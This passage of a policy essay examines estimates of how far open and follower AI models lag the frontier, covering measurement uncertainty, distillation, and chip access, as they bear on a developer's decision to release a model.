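The estimates also differ on which lag is longer. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind in general ability than in cyber skills, while Epoch AI's figures suggest the opposite. The trend is also unclear. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because that hides which capabilities open models have matched. These numbers are of little help to a developer worried about biological weapons.

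Individual scores are also imprecise. In May Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Averages over several models are more precise. Tech Jacks Solutions reports a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points. It adds that the true lag may exceed four months, because closed developers keep their best models out of the comparison. AISI's estimate may instead overstate the lag, because its researchers did not try to get the most out of the open models.

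A more serious problem is that a backward-looking lag doesn't measure how long others will take to match a new model, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. The average gap of 8 points corresponds to four months looking back. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, and OpenAI took more than eight months to close that gap. Followers who improved at that pace would need more than eight months, not four, to reach the current best model.

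In July, AISI estimated that the best open model it had tested was four to seven months behind the frontier. Adding that lag to Mythos Preview's date of 7 April would have put an open equivalent between early August and early November. Epoch AI's October result suggests that the early end of that range was wrong, and the late end would have required open models to make up several months' progress in a few weeks. AISI had reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its previous trends, so a lag measured on earlier models was a poor guide.

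### Followers who depend on the leaders

The lag also depends on what the leaders do, because followers learn from them, sometimes just by reading what they publish. Two students learned from OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 what to build, and every other developer learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview that a model could find thousands of serious flaws.

Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, saves its answers and any visible reasoning steps, then trains its own model to produce similar outputs. The follower still needs a capable model and plenty of computing power, but it avoids much of the leader's trial and error. It also needs access to the stronger model, which the leader can restrict by banning accounts or limiting the model to trusted partners.

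Besides copying, followers can evidently make fast progress of their own once they have a good model to start from. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and all the improvement came from further training. That training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and the company found that the model's cyber skills grew faster than it expected.

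It is uncertain how much Chinese companies would lose without the leaders. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow so closely. If early release causes 10 units of harm for each year of lead time, the harm would then be about 11 units instead of about 5. A developer that uses today's lag in the calculation assumes that it and its competitors will keep publishing and selling access as they do now, but whether to do so is part of its decision.

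When one company withholds a model, developers behind it may still be able to train on the answers of a similar one. Few of them could have trained on Mythos Preview's answers, since only Anthropic's partners had access. But from 23 April they could buy access to GPT-5.5, which was about as good at hacking. OpenAI's release therefore gave ordinary customers a substitute for what Anthropic had withheld, and also gave other developers a model of similar ability to learn from.

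Followers also depend on hardware. In November 2026 the Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips in overseas data centres. American licensing rules began restricting that access the same month. Suppose Moonshot currently releases a major model every six months. Even if it could instantly copy a capability that a leader announced at a random time, its next release would be three months away on average. With yearly releases, the average wait would be six months.

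This is one company's forecast, relayed by anonymous sources, and other Chinese developers may have more chips at home. But it suggests that the speed of replacement depends partly on policy. An American company that urges its government to keep chips from Chinese rivals, then releases a model because those rivals will soon catch up, should at least assume the slower timetable it is lobbying for.
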